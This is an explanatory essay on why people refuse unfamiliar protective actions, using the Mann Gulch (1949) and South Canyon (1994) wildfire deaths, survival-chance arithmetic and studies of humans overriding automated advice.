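# Why people refuse unfamiliar actions that would protect them, and how automated systems should handle override

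## What a counterintuitive protective action is, and the ways to misjudge one

A person who cannot outrun a grass fire can sometimes survive by lighting another fire in front of them. The new fire burns off the grass, and the person lies down in the ashes, where little fuel remains, while the main fire passes. To someone unfamiliar with the idea, this looks like suicide because it puts a second fire across the way out. A foreman did this at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949, and none of his crew would join him.

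Lighting that fire is a counterintuitive protective action, which is an action that lowers the danger but seems to the person asked to take it to raise it. Whether an action fits this definition depends as much on the person as on the action. An instructor who has burned a dozen such patches sees nothing odd in lighting one, but a recruit thinks the person lighting it has gone mad.

Similar actions come up in burning buildings, nuclear control rooms, aircraft and cars. A colleague may propose the strange action, a written procedure may prescribe it, or a machine may start doing it. The person on the spot then has to decide, usually fast, whether to go along. They can go wrong by refusing an action that would have saved lives or by accepting one that gets people killed.

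An override is a person's act of stopping, reversing or replacing what an automated system or a standing procedure is doing. Deference means letting another party's judgement decide, whether a person defers to a machine or a machine to a person. A handover is the transfer of control between an automated system and a person, in either direction. An override has its own dangers. According to *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), people should be able to shut a robot down when it presents a risk, but the shutdown must not harm the crew or the vehicle.

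### The four outcomes

Here, an action is right if, on the facts of that emergency, it gave the person a better chance of surviving than whatever they would otherwise have done. Someone can die after a right action or survive a wrong one by luck, so the outcome alone does not show whether the action was right. There are four possible cases, because a person can accept or refuse either a right action or a wrong one.

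| | The action was right | The action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct adherence: the protection goes ahead | Detrimental adherence: the harm goes ahead |
| The person refuses or stops it | Detrimental override: the protection is lost | Corrective override: the person avoids the harm |

The table's labels come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which reports counts for all four outcomes in an experiment on used-car prices. The 240 participants judged whether a seller was asking too much, with advice from an AI system that was right on exactly three out of four listings. No lives were at stake, but the counts are unusually clean. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. An override was therefore about twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

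That ratio is due in large part to how rarely the advice was wrong. Participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart a little. If the system had been right 95% of the time and participants had been no better or worse at spotting its errors, nearly all their overrides would have been mistakes.

The same experiment gives a reason to count both kinds of error when someone proposes a remedy for one. Some participants saw the system's overall advice along with its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. They followed correct advice more often (74.7%, against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%). The added information made them more likely to follow the system's advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

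Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance on a machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) includes any acceptance of incorrect AI advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the person must first have the correct answer and then drop it for the machine's wrong one. Neither definition fits emergencies very well. The first includes people who were merely unlucky because they had no way of knowing that the instruction was wrong. The second depends on knowing what a person initially thought, which nobody records in a smoke-filled corridor. For emergencies, it is more useful to reserve the term for following a machine when the available evidence shows that it is wrong.

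Many protective actions last for seconds or hours, and a person can change course partway, so accepting or refusing one is not always a single decision. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled, lists four ways control can go wrong. A controller may omit a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. Two kinds of override follow from the timing.

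A premature override stops a correct protective action before it has worked. It belongs with detrimental override in the table, even if the person accepted the action for the first few minutes. A delayed override stops a harmful action or procedure too late to prevent the harm. It is awkward to classify because the person eventually made the correct decision, but judged by its result, it belongs with detrimental adherence.

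Design can push people towards overriding too late or too early. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because restarting the system is slow and costly. The paper suggests a button that interrupts the automation only for a set time, with the system still active in the background. That should help against delayed override, but it would presumably also make premature override easier, since people could also use the button to interrupt an action that is saving them. The same goes for the rule in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) that systems must always allow a user to override them.

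### Refusal as a comparison of survival chances

Suppose a person cares only about surviving and has two options, the strange action and the usual response. Let p be the person's belief that the strange action works, a the chance of survival if it does, b the chance of survival if it does not, and s the chance the person believes the usual response offers. Accepting makes sense if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > s.

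As long as a is larger than b, this is the same as asking whether p exceeds (s − b)/(a − b).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firefighter thinks lying down with the foreman in a burned patch would give a 95% chance of survival if the trick works and 5% if it does not, and that running for the ridge would give 40%. Lying down is the better choice only if p, the probability that the trick works, is above (0.40 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.39. The firefighter has never heard of the trick and puts p at 0.2. By that estimate, the chance of survival from lying down is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, which is lower than the 0.40 from running, so the firefighter runs.

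Suppose that the trick does work, and that the fire is much faster than it looks, so running offers only a 10% chance of survival. The firefighter who runs has given up a 95% chance for a 10% chance, reasoning correctly from mistaken beliefs about the trick and the fire's speed. Thomas similarly says that accidents often occur when a controller, human or automatic, has an incorrect model of the process it controls.

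The firefighter in that example held two wrong beliefs, and correcting either would have been enough. If p rises above 0.39, the firefighter stays. The firefighter also stays if p remains at 0.2 and only the belief about running is corrected, from 40% to 10%, because 0.23 for staying is then higher than 0.10 for running. A leader who has no time to explain why the unfamiliar action works may therefore do better to say, truthfully, that the usual one will fail.

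By the same comparison, a person can reasonably accept an action that kills them. Someone who puts p at 0.6 values the strange action at 0.59, prefers it to a 40% chance of outrunning the fire, and dies if it was the wrong action. Calling this person gullible and the runner stubborn does not help explain either choice.

Much of p is a judgement about the source. A nuisance activation is a warning or automatic intervention that comes when the person did not need it, and each one gives the person a reason to lower p the next time. If nine of the last ten alarms were nuisances, ignoring the eleventh may be quite sensible on the record, whatever happens next. The order can also count as evidence in its own favour. Experienced foremen do not light fires in front of their crews for amusement, and a crew member who knows this foreman well might raise p on that ground alone. (The formal case for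 having a machine defer to a person likewise depends on what the person may know that the machine does not.)

This calculation is a standard for judging afterwards whether a refusal was reasonable given what the person believed. People don't work it out while fleeing a fire, and it assumes that their beliefs were definite enough to compare. The organisational theorist Karl Weick doubted that they always are. In an article reprinted in *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop*, a US Forest Service report (Putnam, 1995), he shifts attention from decision making to sensemaking, his term for how people form a workable account of what is happening and what to do next. He argues that until they have such an account, there is nothing to decide. On that view, some people refuse an order because it means nothing to them, not because they estimate p to be low, and they do what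 they would have done anyway.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time until harm minus the time the protective action takes. To use invented numbers again, if a fire will arrive in 60 seconds, and burning a patch and getting into it takes 25, the window is 35 seconds. A group would use all of it by spending 15 seconds on an explanation, 10 on a question and its answer, and 10 looking at one another to see who will move first.

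Nuclear engineers also calculate the decision window, under other names. An analysis published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) simulated a two-loop pressurised water reactor to find the latest time at which an operator could act by hand, for instance by starting the auxiliary feedwater, and still meet the safety criteria. The time available was longer than the time the action needed, and the analysts counted the difference, which is the decision window, as additional available time. Their phrase "time window" refers to all of the time available. Both the time available and the time needed are uncertain in practice, so later NRC-funded work looked for ways to determine the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) makes a similar comparison for handovers in automated cars, and proposes that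 the car predict how long the driver will need to take over and adjust the warning time to suit.

Explanation, checking and consent all use up the time available to act, and the delay can do more harm than they do good. In the firefighter example, a good explanation might raise p from 0.2 to 0.8 but leave too little time to burn a proper patch, so that the chance of surviving in it, if the trick works, falls from 95% to 45%. Accepting now gives a survival chance of 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.37, which is lower than running seemed to offer at the start. The firefighter may well still agree, because stopping to listen has also made running more dangerous. If the firefighter had held the same belief before the fire came, accepting at once would have given a survival chance of 0.77.

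There is a strong case for persuading people in advance. Putnam, who organised the 1995 workshop, wrote that drought and more severe fires since 1990 had shortened the time firefighters have to choose between running and getting under a fire shelter, and he wanted survival actions practised until they became the dominant response. Another way to save time is to let a machine act without asking. But the person then encounters the unfamiliar action when it is already under way, and the likely error becomes overriding it too soon.

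### Stress and practised responses

A common explanation of refusal does not depend on what people believe. Weick wrote in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* that people under pressure regress to their most habitual responses. He cited a 1959 paper by Barthol and Ku. Newer laboratory work gives this idea less support than its popularity suggests.

Psychologists separate goal-directed control from habit. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022) describes a goal-directed system that learns which action brings a wanted outcome, and a habitual system that ties a response to a cue without linking it to the outcome. In two experiments, in 2009 and 2010, Schwabe and Wolf found that stressed people kept choosing a symbol that had earned them a food even after they had eaten their fill of it. The 2022 study also found that stress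 weakened people's representations of outcomes and strengthened their representations of responses.

*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) repeated both of the Schwabe and Wolf experiments as exactly as possible, with 80 and 95 people in the final samples, and did not find a shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour. Stressed participants, who held a hand in ice-cold water while an experimenter watched and criticised them, behaved no more habitually than unstressed participants. But the unstressed participants had not behaved in a goal-directed way either, so the experiments could not show whether stress reduces goal-directed behaviour, and the result is weak evidence for or against the shift.

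Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used a different task and got a clearer answer. Their 129 participants practised particular key presses over 784 trials, then had to give responses that sometimes clashed with the practised ones. They made more errors when the responses clashed, and stress did not change the size of that effect. The evidence for no difference was about five times stronger than the evidence for a difference. Some earlier studies had found an effect of stress only in particular people, such as those with a strong hormonal reaction or poor working memory.

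These experiments did not reproduce the conditions of a fire. The participants were healthy young adults, their habits were only an afternoon old, and the stress came from cold water or a mock job interview. Weick may still be right about people in mortal danger who have drilled for years. But Zwosta and colleagues found that a practised response interferes with a different one in calm people as well as stressed ones, so a crew could fall back on its training even without panicking.

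### Which cases become known

Strange orders become famous when they save people, or when people die refusing them and an inquiry later finds that the orders were right. When a strange order is wrong and everyone sensibly ignores it, the crew leaves safely by the usual route, and there is little record of the event beyond the stories they tell.

Putnam complained that fire agencies recorded deaths well but did not collect near misses, which, he wrote, "strongly biases our view of normal, routine behaviors." He was not writing about strange orders in particular, but the bias should apply fairly strongly to them. In another invented example, 20 of 100 strange orders are right, and people refuse nine in ten of both the right and the wrong ones. They accept 2 right orders and 8 wrong ones, and refuse 18 right ones and 72 wrong ones. If only the 72 go unrecorded, the files hold 28 cases, and in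 20 of them the strange order was right. A reader of the files would conclude that strange orders are right about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

An experiment avoids this problem because it counts every trial, including the ones where nothing went wrong. Accident histories still have the problem, so they are poor evidence of how high p should be the next time a strange order comes, though they are good evidence of how a particular refusal came about and what the people involved knew at the time.

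## The escape fire at Mann Gulch, 1949

Mann Gulch is a short, steep valley that runs down to the Missouri River about 20 miles north of Helena, Montana. On 5 August 1949, when the temperature in Helena reached 97°F, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who reach remote fires by air, parachuted into its upper end. The fire covered about 60 acres on the ridge across the gulch and looked routine to their foreman, Wagner Dodge. Jim Harrison, a fire guard from a nearby campground, joined them on the ground. About two hours after the jump, the fire overran all sixteen men. Dodge, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey survived uninjured, and the other thirteen died.

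Most of what is known about the end comes from those three men. They testified to a board of inquiry seven weeks later, and the transcript is the U.S. Forest Service's *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire* (1949). In *Mann Gulch Fire* (1993), Rothermel, a fire researcher at the Forest Service's laboratory in Missoula, combined the survivors' accounts with mathematical models of fire spread to work out where the crew and the fire had been. Norman Maclean, who was writing a book about the deaths, had asked for Rothermel's help and had gone back to the gulch with Sallee and Rumsey in 1978.

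### The last twenty minutes

At about 5:40 p.m. Dodge and Harrison caught up with the crew, who were walking down the north side of the gulch towards the river. Dodge had seen the fire begin to boil up and wanted everyone out of the canyon, after which he hoped to attack the fire from the rear. They went on for another five minutes, about 400 yards, and then found fire between them and the river. Burning fragments had blown across the mouth of the gulch and started new fires in the timber on their side.

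Dodge turned the crew around at about 5:45 and led them back up the gulch, angling up the slope. At about 5:53 he told them to drop their heavy equipment. At about 5:55 they came out of the trees into open grass, where he stopped and lit his fire. Rothermel estimated that the main fire reached the burned patch about 30 seconds later, caught the slowest men at 5:56 and caught the four who had got furthest at 5:57.

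| Leg | Distance | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back to dropping tools, 5:45 to 5:53 | 450 yards | 170 | 170 to 280 |
| Dropping tools to the escape fire, 5:53 to 5:55 | 240 yards | 360 | 360 to 610 |
| Beyond the escape fire, slowest men, 5:55 to 5:56 | about 100 yards | about 400 | 600 to 750 |

The men sped up on every leg, from about 2 miles an hour to about 4½, on loose rock, in smoke, across a slope as steep as 76% in places. The fire sped up more because it was burning uphill with the wind behind it, and as the trees thinned, the wind could reach the ground and the fuel changed from forest litter to dry grass. Dodge had headed for the lighter fuel to get away from the heavy timber across the canyon. The lighter fuel made the fire faster, though it also made his escape fire possible.

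Rothermel warns that these times are reconstructed estimates. He worked back from Harrison's watch, which stopped at 5:56. For example, he got 5:53 from testimony that the fire was 75 to 100 yards behind the men when they dropped their tools, a distance the fire in his model would cover in about a minute. The crew's speeds therefore depend partly on the fire's calculated speeds. The distances are uncertain too. Rothermel used 240 yards from the tools to the escape fire, but Sallee told the U.S. Forest Service board that the crew went no more than 75 yards before reaching the grass. Gustafson, the Service's chief of fire control, walked the ground four days after the fire and found the tools about 1,000 feet from the burned patch.

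People also disagree about the timing. Dodge said he looked at his watch at 6:10, when he could first sit up, after the main fire had been on him for about five minutes, which would put its arrival near 6:05. Another recovered watch read 5:42, and Weick, following Maclean, reports that a member of the inquiry team persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and a ranger in 1951 to alter their testimony about the timing. These discrepancies could move the whole sequence earlier or later, but they have less effect on the length of each step. What the men could have done about Dodge's order depends on one step that lasted perhaps half a minute.

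### Why burned grass protects

A grass fire can be extremely hot, but it has little fuel in any one place, and dry grass is so thin that it catches at once and burns out in seconds. Rothermel estimated that the flames on that slope were 10 to 40 feet long and 1,500 to 1,800°F. Heat like that kills mainly by damaging the lungs. Where the grass has already burned, the main fire has almost no fuel, so it passes around the patch. Someone lying in the middle is then far enough from the flames to survive the heat, and can breathe the cooler air close to the ground.

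Dodge lit one clump of bunchgrass with a match. He told the board that by the time he had tried to light another and looked up, an area 100 feet square was ablaze. He waited a few seconds for the inside to burn out, then stepped through the flames at the edge, as he had planned. He later said that as the main fire passed over him, its wind lifted him off the ground three times.

In heavy timber this would probably have killed him. Logs and deep litter keep burning long after a fire's front has passed, so a patch lit half a minute before people needed it would still be on fire. Fred Stillings, who ran the smokejumper programme, told the U.S. Forest Service board that the method would not work in the much more heavily timbered country where his men usually fought fires. He knew of no training in it and no other case of its use. 100 Fires Project (2023), a collection of lessons from past fires,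 lists as one lesson of Mann Gulch that timber fires west of the Continental Divide behave differently from grass fires east of it. The crew had flown from Missoula, on the western side.

The men had, however, learned something close to the escape fire. Stillings said that instructors covered the common ways of evading a hot fire, including cutting back through the front into ground that had already burned. Dodge had received the same advice. At Mann Gulch, following it would have meant crossing 250 to 300 feet of almost solid flame, so he lit a fire to create his own patch of burned ground. He had never lit an escape fire before. "It just seemed the logical thing to do," he said.

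Sallee and Rumsey had learned in training that a fire slows down when it reaches the top of a ridge. They could see the ridge, about 200 yards up the slope by Sallee's estimate. They therefore had a sound reason to keep running rather than take the unfamiliar step of entering the escape fire.

### Weick's account

Karl Weick thought the trouble began long before anyone lit the escape fire. His article (in the USDA Forest Service reprint), which draws on Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992), starts with the crew's expectations. They expected a 10:00 fire, their term for one that a crew can surround by ten o'clock the next morning, and other things they saw seemed to confirm this. Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat, which suggested to the crew that the fire wasn't serious, and one of the jumpers, David Navon, was taking pictures of it.

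The testimony supports Weick on this. Sallee said the fire was creeping along when they arrived and that he first worried when Dodge sent them back up the hill. Rumsey remembered the fire flaring up as "a very interesting spectacle" and said this was about all they thought of it. Dodge was worried by then, but Rumsey found it hard to tell what Dodge was thinking. The official forecast would not have alarmed them either. *Mann Gulch Montana August 5 1949*, a training summary from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), gives the predicted fire danger as "low", although readings at a nearby ranger station indicated greater danger.

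In Weick's account, the crew's organisation next began to break down. Dodge, the leader, had chosen the route and given the orders, while his second in command, William Hellman, walked at the back and checked that the men in between had understood them. Dodge left Hellman to lead when he went to find Harrison, and again when he and Harrison went back to eat. This left nobody at the back to repeat orders, and Hellman was more used to carrying out orders than devising them. The line split into two groups, about 500 feet apart by Sallee's estimate.

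Then Dodge returned, turned everyone away from the river, and some minutes later told them to throw away their tools. Weick considers this order very important because a firefighter running from a fire without tools may no longer know what he is there to do. He thinks that Dodge lost his authority when the men lost their tools, and that each man began to see himself as an endangered individual instead of a member of a crew.

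So when Dodge lit a fire across what looked like the only way out, the men could neither make sense of it nor trust the man who lit it. Weick calls this a cosmology episode, in which people suddenly feel that the world is no longer orderly and at the same time lose the means of making sense of it again. He adopts Freud's idea that the break-up of a group causes panic, whereas earlier writers had thought that panic broke up the group. He notes that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and that Dodge kept thinking of the crew as a group, and he believes this helped all three control their fear.

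Weick proposes four sources of resilience that make this kind of collapse less likely. The first is improvisation, or making something workable out of what is at hand. The second is a virtual role system, in which each person keeps the whole crew's roles in mind and can fill a gap or work out what the leader must be trying to do. The third is an attitude of wisdom, which means treating one's own knowledge as incomplete and watching for signs that a fire is not the expected kind. The fourth is respectful interaction, in which people report honestly what they see and take seriously what others report.

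One fire cannot test these proposals, but Mann Gulch shows a difficulty with improvisation. Dodge improvised superbly, but nobody else could recognise the escape fire because he had only just thought of it. Talking to the crew earlier might have helped more. Dodge told the board that he had no conversation with anyone between the turn and where they dropped the tools, about eight minutes by Rothermel's figures. He had not yet thought of lighting an escape fire, but he could have told the crew that the main fire had cut them off and might outrun them.

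### What the men heard and understood

Parrish, Clark and Holloway later applied Weick's ideas to another fatal fire in *Collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (2020). The testimony from Mann Gulch fits the last part of Weick's account less well than the first. When Seth Jackson, a Forest Service safety officer, asked Sallee at the hearing whether he had noticed any panic, Sallee said no, the men all seemed fairly cool. Dodge said that nobody was stampeding when he stopped to light his fire. Gustafson found the abandoned shovels and other hand tools inside a circle about 100 feet across, which he took as a sign that the men were still together when they dropped them.

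The men were also still following orders two minutes before the escape fire. They turned round when Dodge told them to. When he told them to drop their heavy equipment, most dropped more than that, though Rumsey said that some seemed reluctant to part with their tools and that he took a shovel from Eldon Diettert himself. Hellman was still filling his role as second in command, and stopped there to hurry the others along. Weick could reply that dropping the tools broke down the crew's organization, but the main evidence for that is that the men ignored the next order, which is what his theory has to explain.

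A simpler explanation is that many of the men did not hear Dodge. He said he told at least eight of them that they would have to burn off some of the light fuel and get inside the burned area, and he thought the nearest ones understood at least that he wanted them inside. Of the two other survivors, Sallee remembered hearing only "Up this way," and Rumsey, a little behind Dodge, remembered hearing no instruction over the roar of the main fire.

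They also hardly knew Dodge, who had never worked on a fire with them and knew only three by name. The smokejumpers rotated men through a jump list, and 100 Fires Project notes that this made it hard for jumpers and their leaders to keep working relationships. Stillings had departed from the rotation for this fire and picked Dodge because he wanted his best man in charge. Weick also uses the crew's unfamiliarity with Dodge in his account, so it is not evidence against him. But it can explain much of their refusal without any collapse of identity, since a man has less reason to trust an odd order from someone he does not know.

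Training should have made the men more likely to follow their foreman. Instructors told recruits always to do so, and Stillings said the instructors' best argument was that, as far as they knew, nobody in the region since 1910 had burned while following a foreman. Both survivors remembered the rule, but it did not cover what to do when they could not make out what the foreman wanted.

Sallee thought Dodge wanted the men to run up alongside the new fire, which would slow the main one. He hesitated briefly, wondering what the new fire was for, and then did what he thought Dodge was asking. He understood the real plan only when he looked back from the top of the ridge. Rumsey thought the new fire was a good idea but was not sure he had understood why. "I kept thinking the ridge," he told the board. He had some notion of crossing into the burned patch if he had to, but forgot it when he felt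 the heat of the main fire on his back.

Rumsey's testimony also conflicts with Weick's account in another way. Weick describes men who could no longer make sense of anything, but Rumsey had a clear idea of what was happening and what to do. He thought that a fire dies down at a ridge, that the ridge was close, and that he would be safe there. In terms of the earlier comparison of survival chances, he rated his chances of reaching safety at the ridge so highly that Dodge's fire could improve them only slightly, however well it worked. When Gustafson asked whether he would have gone into Dodge's fire if the ridge had been 1,500 feet away, Rumsey said that he did not know.

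"Refusal" therefore describes perhaps one man. Dodge heard someone say, "To hell with this, I am getting out of here!" and Rumsey heard something similar, though he doubted that many others did. Weick, following Maclean, takes the speaker to be Hellman. Rumsey told the board he thought he could identify the man, but nobody asked for the name. Hellman's position is also in doubt, because Dodge placed him at the front by the escape fire and Sallee placed him near the tail.

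Some testimony suggests that more of them knew what they were turning down. The chairman of the U.S. Forest Service board asked Sallee whether the men who made for the ridge had knowingly chosen their own plan over Dodge's, and Sallee said he believed so. One reason he gave was that Rumsey had realised what Dodge wanted, but Rumsey said he did not believe he had. The nearest thing to evidence from one of the dead comes from Joseph Sylvia, who died of his burns the next day. During the night he told a ranger that he would not have been hurt if he had followed Dodge's instructions. But Dodge had found Sylvia and looked after him after the fire passed, so Sylvia may have learned only then what the instructions meant.

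Dodge shouted at the rest of the men as they went by, and they paid no attention. "They seemed to have something on their minds," he said, "all headed in one direction." He believed they could hear him. They may have heard him and decided against joining him, or heard only noise, and the record does not show which.

### Whether Dodge's fire cut off his own men

Dodge's fire might have endangered his crew. A grass fire lit in front of a crew, with a strong wind behind it, should run in the direction the crew is running. If Dodge's fire did that, it could have overtaken the men ahead of him or closed off their way out. Gustafson told the board that this possibility had bothered him when he first went into the gulch.

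Rothermel argues instead that Dodge's fire burned straight up the slope towards the ridge, as Sallee reported. The crew had been moving across the slope, up the canyon, so the fire was to the left of their line of travel. Rothermel admits that this is not what anyone would normally expect. He thinks the column of hot air rising from the main fire was directly overhead at that moment and drew the air upwards, leaving a brief calm at ground level. With no wind to push it along the canyon, a small fire would climb the hill. He also cites the report that Dodge used book matches, which rarely stay alight in a wind.

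The calm is a conjecture to explain what Sallee saw. His observation is firmer, since he described the escape fire's direction to the board within two months. Both he and Rumsey said that the fire did not make their escape harder, and they were well placed to judge because they ran up its right-hand edge. They could not say whether it hindered the men behind them. Hellman went up the left side, between Dodge's fire and the main one, and reached the top with fatal burns. The escape fire may have narrowed his way out, though he did get over the ridge.

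The main fire is enough to explain what happened to the men who ran on up the canyon, even without Dodge's escape fire. At 600 feet a minute or more, it would have covered the 100 yards to the slowest of them in half a minute.

### Who could have reached the ash

Sallee thought the crew would have lived if they had gone into the burned patch, and the board agreed. At the time, Dodge rated the chances there as "more than even." Time was a much tighter constraint than space, since a patch 100 feet square has room for sixteen people.

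Sallee estimated that the main fire was about 50 yards away when Dodge lit his escape fire. Rothermel calculates that it would have covered that distance in 15 to 30 seconds. Dodge remembered the crew stretching back about 150 feet from him, so at 360 feet a minute the last man would have needed 25 seconds to reach him. That left the man about five seconds to hear the order, believe it and step through the flames if the main fire took 30 seconds, but he could not have reached Dodge in time if it took 15. Dodge said that the last man passed him seconds before the fire arrived, so the fire probably took closer to 30 seconds, unless the line was shorter than he remembered.

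The men at the front had perhaps 20 seconds to decide, and the grass took some of that time to burn out, so a man who looked at the patch immediately would have seen it full of flames. Rothermel thinks the crew paused for no more than 15 seconds before running on.

Four of the dead probably never had the choice of entering the escape fire. Searchers found their bodies 375 yards beyond it. To stop beside Dodge and still get that far, they would have had to run uphill at about 6½ miles an hour in heat and smoke. Rothermel thinks it more likely that they were already ahead of Dodge when he lit the fire. That leaves eleven men besides Dodge. Dodge counted at least eight near him. Sallee thought only he, Rumsey and Diettert were there, though he allowed that some of the others were quite close. On those figures, between three and eight men had a fair chance of reaching the ash, and the others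 had one only if they went in without slowing down.

Four men took the steep, direct line to the ridge, and two of them, Sallee and Rumsey, lived. They found a crevice in the band of rock below the top and then sheltered on a rockslide. Diettert died near the foot of the rock, and Hellman died the next day. The other eleven men who ran all died. Going straight up may have given a man who was level with Dodge and still fairly fresh nearly as good a chance of survival as lying down in the ash, but it gave the men at the back very little chance.

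No foreman could have explained the idea to strangers in 20 seconds over that noise. Gustafson asked Rumsey whether he would have gone in if he had understood. Rumsey said he surely would have if he had seen it on a blackboard, watched someone do it and had it explained, "but of course you never can tell for sure."

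## Firefighters who kept their tools: South Canyon, 1994, and later fires

Fourteen firefighters died on the South Canyon fire near Glenwood Springs, Colorado, on 6 July 1994. Unlike the men at Mann Gulch, they did not need to grasp a new idea to save themselves. All fourteen carried a fire shelter, a folding cover that a trapped firefighter lies under. An order to drop a heavy pack and run is also easy to understand. They kept their packs and tools anyway, and twelve had no time to get under a shelter.

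### What a fire shelter can and cannot do

The fire shelter used in 1994 was a small tent of aluminium foil bonded to glass cloth. A firefighter scraped away anything on the ground that would burn, got underneath with feet towards the fire, and held the edges down. The foil reflected radiant heat from distant flames, and the shelter kept out some smoke. It protected much less against flames that touched it. Heat weakened the bond between foil and cloth, and a violent wind could then crack the foil and tear it away. If an edge lifted, flames underneath could destroy the shelter in seconds.

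At South Canyon, according to the South Canyon Fire Accident Investigation Team (1994), eight smokejumpers lay under shelters in grassy openings on a sparsely wooded ridge. One of them, Tony Petrilli, said the fire passed about 200 yards away and the temperature inside his shelter reached 110°F. All eight walked out unhurt. A ninth smokejumper, Dale Longanecker, survived lower on the same ridge without opening his shelter.

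Two other jumpers, James Thrash and Roger Roth, got fully under their shelters on a slope covered in dense oak brush, and both died. The team estimated the temperature there at 900 to 1,600°F. Shelters had withstood that heat on other fires, but here the wind was extreme and both men had laid their shelters across the fire's path. One had packs under his shelter, and flares inside them caught fire. Someone beside the other man may have lifted the edge of his shelter. About 60 feet farther down the slope, it was too hot for anyone to survive, even in a shelter.

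### The walk up the fireline

Lightning started the fire on a ridge on 2 July. By the afternoon of 6 July, 49 people were fighting it, and some of them were cutting a fireline, a strip cleared of fuel, downhill through the oak on the ridge's west flank. Several had objected to this. When smokejumpers asked Don Mackey, who was in charge of them, where the safe areas were, he said there weren't any. The smokejumpers had already moved their parachute gear off the fire that morning because they thought the whole drainage might burn.

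Quentin Rhoades, one of the smokejumpers, decided not to go down the hill. But when he saw others start digging, he concluded that he must have missed something, since he had not been on a fire for nearly two years. Weick's *South Canyon Revisited*, a talk to the 1995 Forest Service workshop, uses Rhoades as an example of how people who commit themselves publicly to a risky job look for reasons to think it safe. Rhoades had a copy of the standard fire orders in his bag and chose not to look at it. He said he knew the crew was violating "too many to contemplate."

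At about 3:20 p.m. a cold front brought strong winds. Forecasters had issued a warning the evening before, but the investigators found no one on the fire who knew of it. At about 4:00 the fire crossed the bottom of the drainage, below the people on the west flank. Mackey sent eight jumpers up towards ground that had already burned, then went to check on the rest. Nine members of the Prineville Hotshots, a highly trained crew from Oregon, and three jumpers were walking back up the fireline, and Mackey followed them.

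The firefighters walked for about five minutes. The brush was up to 12 feet high, and folds in the slope hid the fire below them. Brad Haugh, who was waiting near the top, thought they had no idea what was behind them. He remembered them moving slowly, "tools still in hand, packs in place," with one man carrying a chainsaw on his shoulder.

Then burning fragments started a new fire directly below the line of people. Haugh and another firefighter, Kevin Erickson, yelled at them to drop their equipment and run. Thrash, at the head of the line, told them to use their shelters. Both orders were standard, but nobody could obey both, because opening a shelter means stopping. When Thrash and Roth stopped, most of the others did too. Eric Hipke kept running and got over the ridge with burns. Scott Blecha also ran, and died 121 feet from the top, where a shelter would have saved him.

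Haugh told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that he looked back and saw people running while they pulled at the shelters on their belts. His account is hard to reconcile with Putnam's statement in *The Collapse of Decisionmaking and Organizational Structure on Storm King Mountain* (1996) that very few firefighters tried to use their shelters.

The other two who died, Richard Tyler and Robert Browning, had been directing the helicopter from the ridge. Firefighters fleeing down the east side shouted at the pair to follow. Tyler and Browning shouted back that the others should follow them, and ran north along the ridge. The fire caught them in a rocky chute, about a minute short of an outcrop they were probably trying to reach. They were still carrying their tools, packs and flight helmets. The people who went east all lived, but their route was also risky, as fire filled the mouth of that drainage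 30 to 40 minutes after the last of them left.

### Whether dropping the packs would have been enough

The South Canyon Fire Accident Investigation Team calculated whether the firefighters on the west flank could have reached the ridge ahead of the fire in two scenarios. In the first, the firefighters kept their gear but ran the whole way. In the second, they dropped everything at the start and used the same effort to go faster. They reached the ridge in time in both, provided that they saw the danger from the start. The team called this analysis incomplete because it did not yet have the autopsy reports and still had witnesses to interview.

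Ted Putnam, a member of the team, estimated that people without packs and tools would have moved 15 to 20% faster. By the team's distances, the group covered about 1,425 feet before the fire trapped them, walking the first 1,108 and running the last 317. Moving 15 to 20% faster throughout would have taken them roughly 214 to 285 feet farther in the same time. The two clusters of bodies lay 212 and 270 feet from the top, so dropping the packs and tools at the start would have been just about enough for them to reach it.

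Dropping the packs would have helped much less once they began to run. Over 317 feet, the same increase in speed would have gained only 48 to 63 feet, leaving everyone in both clusters short of the ridge. The extra distance might still have helped someone who then used a shelter, because the heat decreased towards the top. But most of the benefit was gone by the time Haugh and Erickson were shouting.

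The speed of the fire is uncertain too. Erickson guessed that it climbed from the new ignition to the ridge in 30 seconds, while the investigators estimated about two minutes, with the fire accelerating to more than 15 feet per second. Butler, Bartlette and colleagues (1998), in *Fire Behavior Associated with the 1994 South Canyon Fire*, spent much longer on the reconstruction and put the uphill runs at 6 to 9 feet per second. They left human behaviour to later studies, so their work bears on the packs mainly through those speeds: a slower fire makes it more believable that the small gain from dropping a pack would have been enough. They also advised firefighters to judge an escape route against the most intense fire that could occur, whatever the fire has done so far.

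Putnam (1995), in *Analysis of escape efforts and personal protective equipment on the South Canyon Fire*, was more definite than the team, concluding that holding on to tools and packs had prevented many of the firefighters from escaping. That is probably right about the whole walk, because the packs slowed the group, which did not know it needed the extra time. But people drop their packs at the start of a walk only if they already believe they are in danger, and by the team's first calculation, a group that believed this could have run to safety with its packs on.

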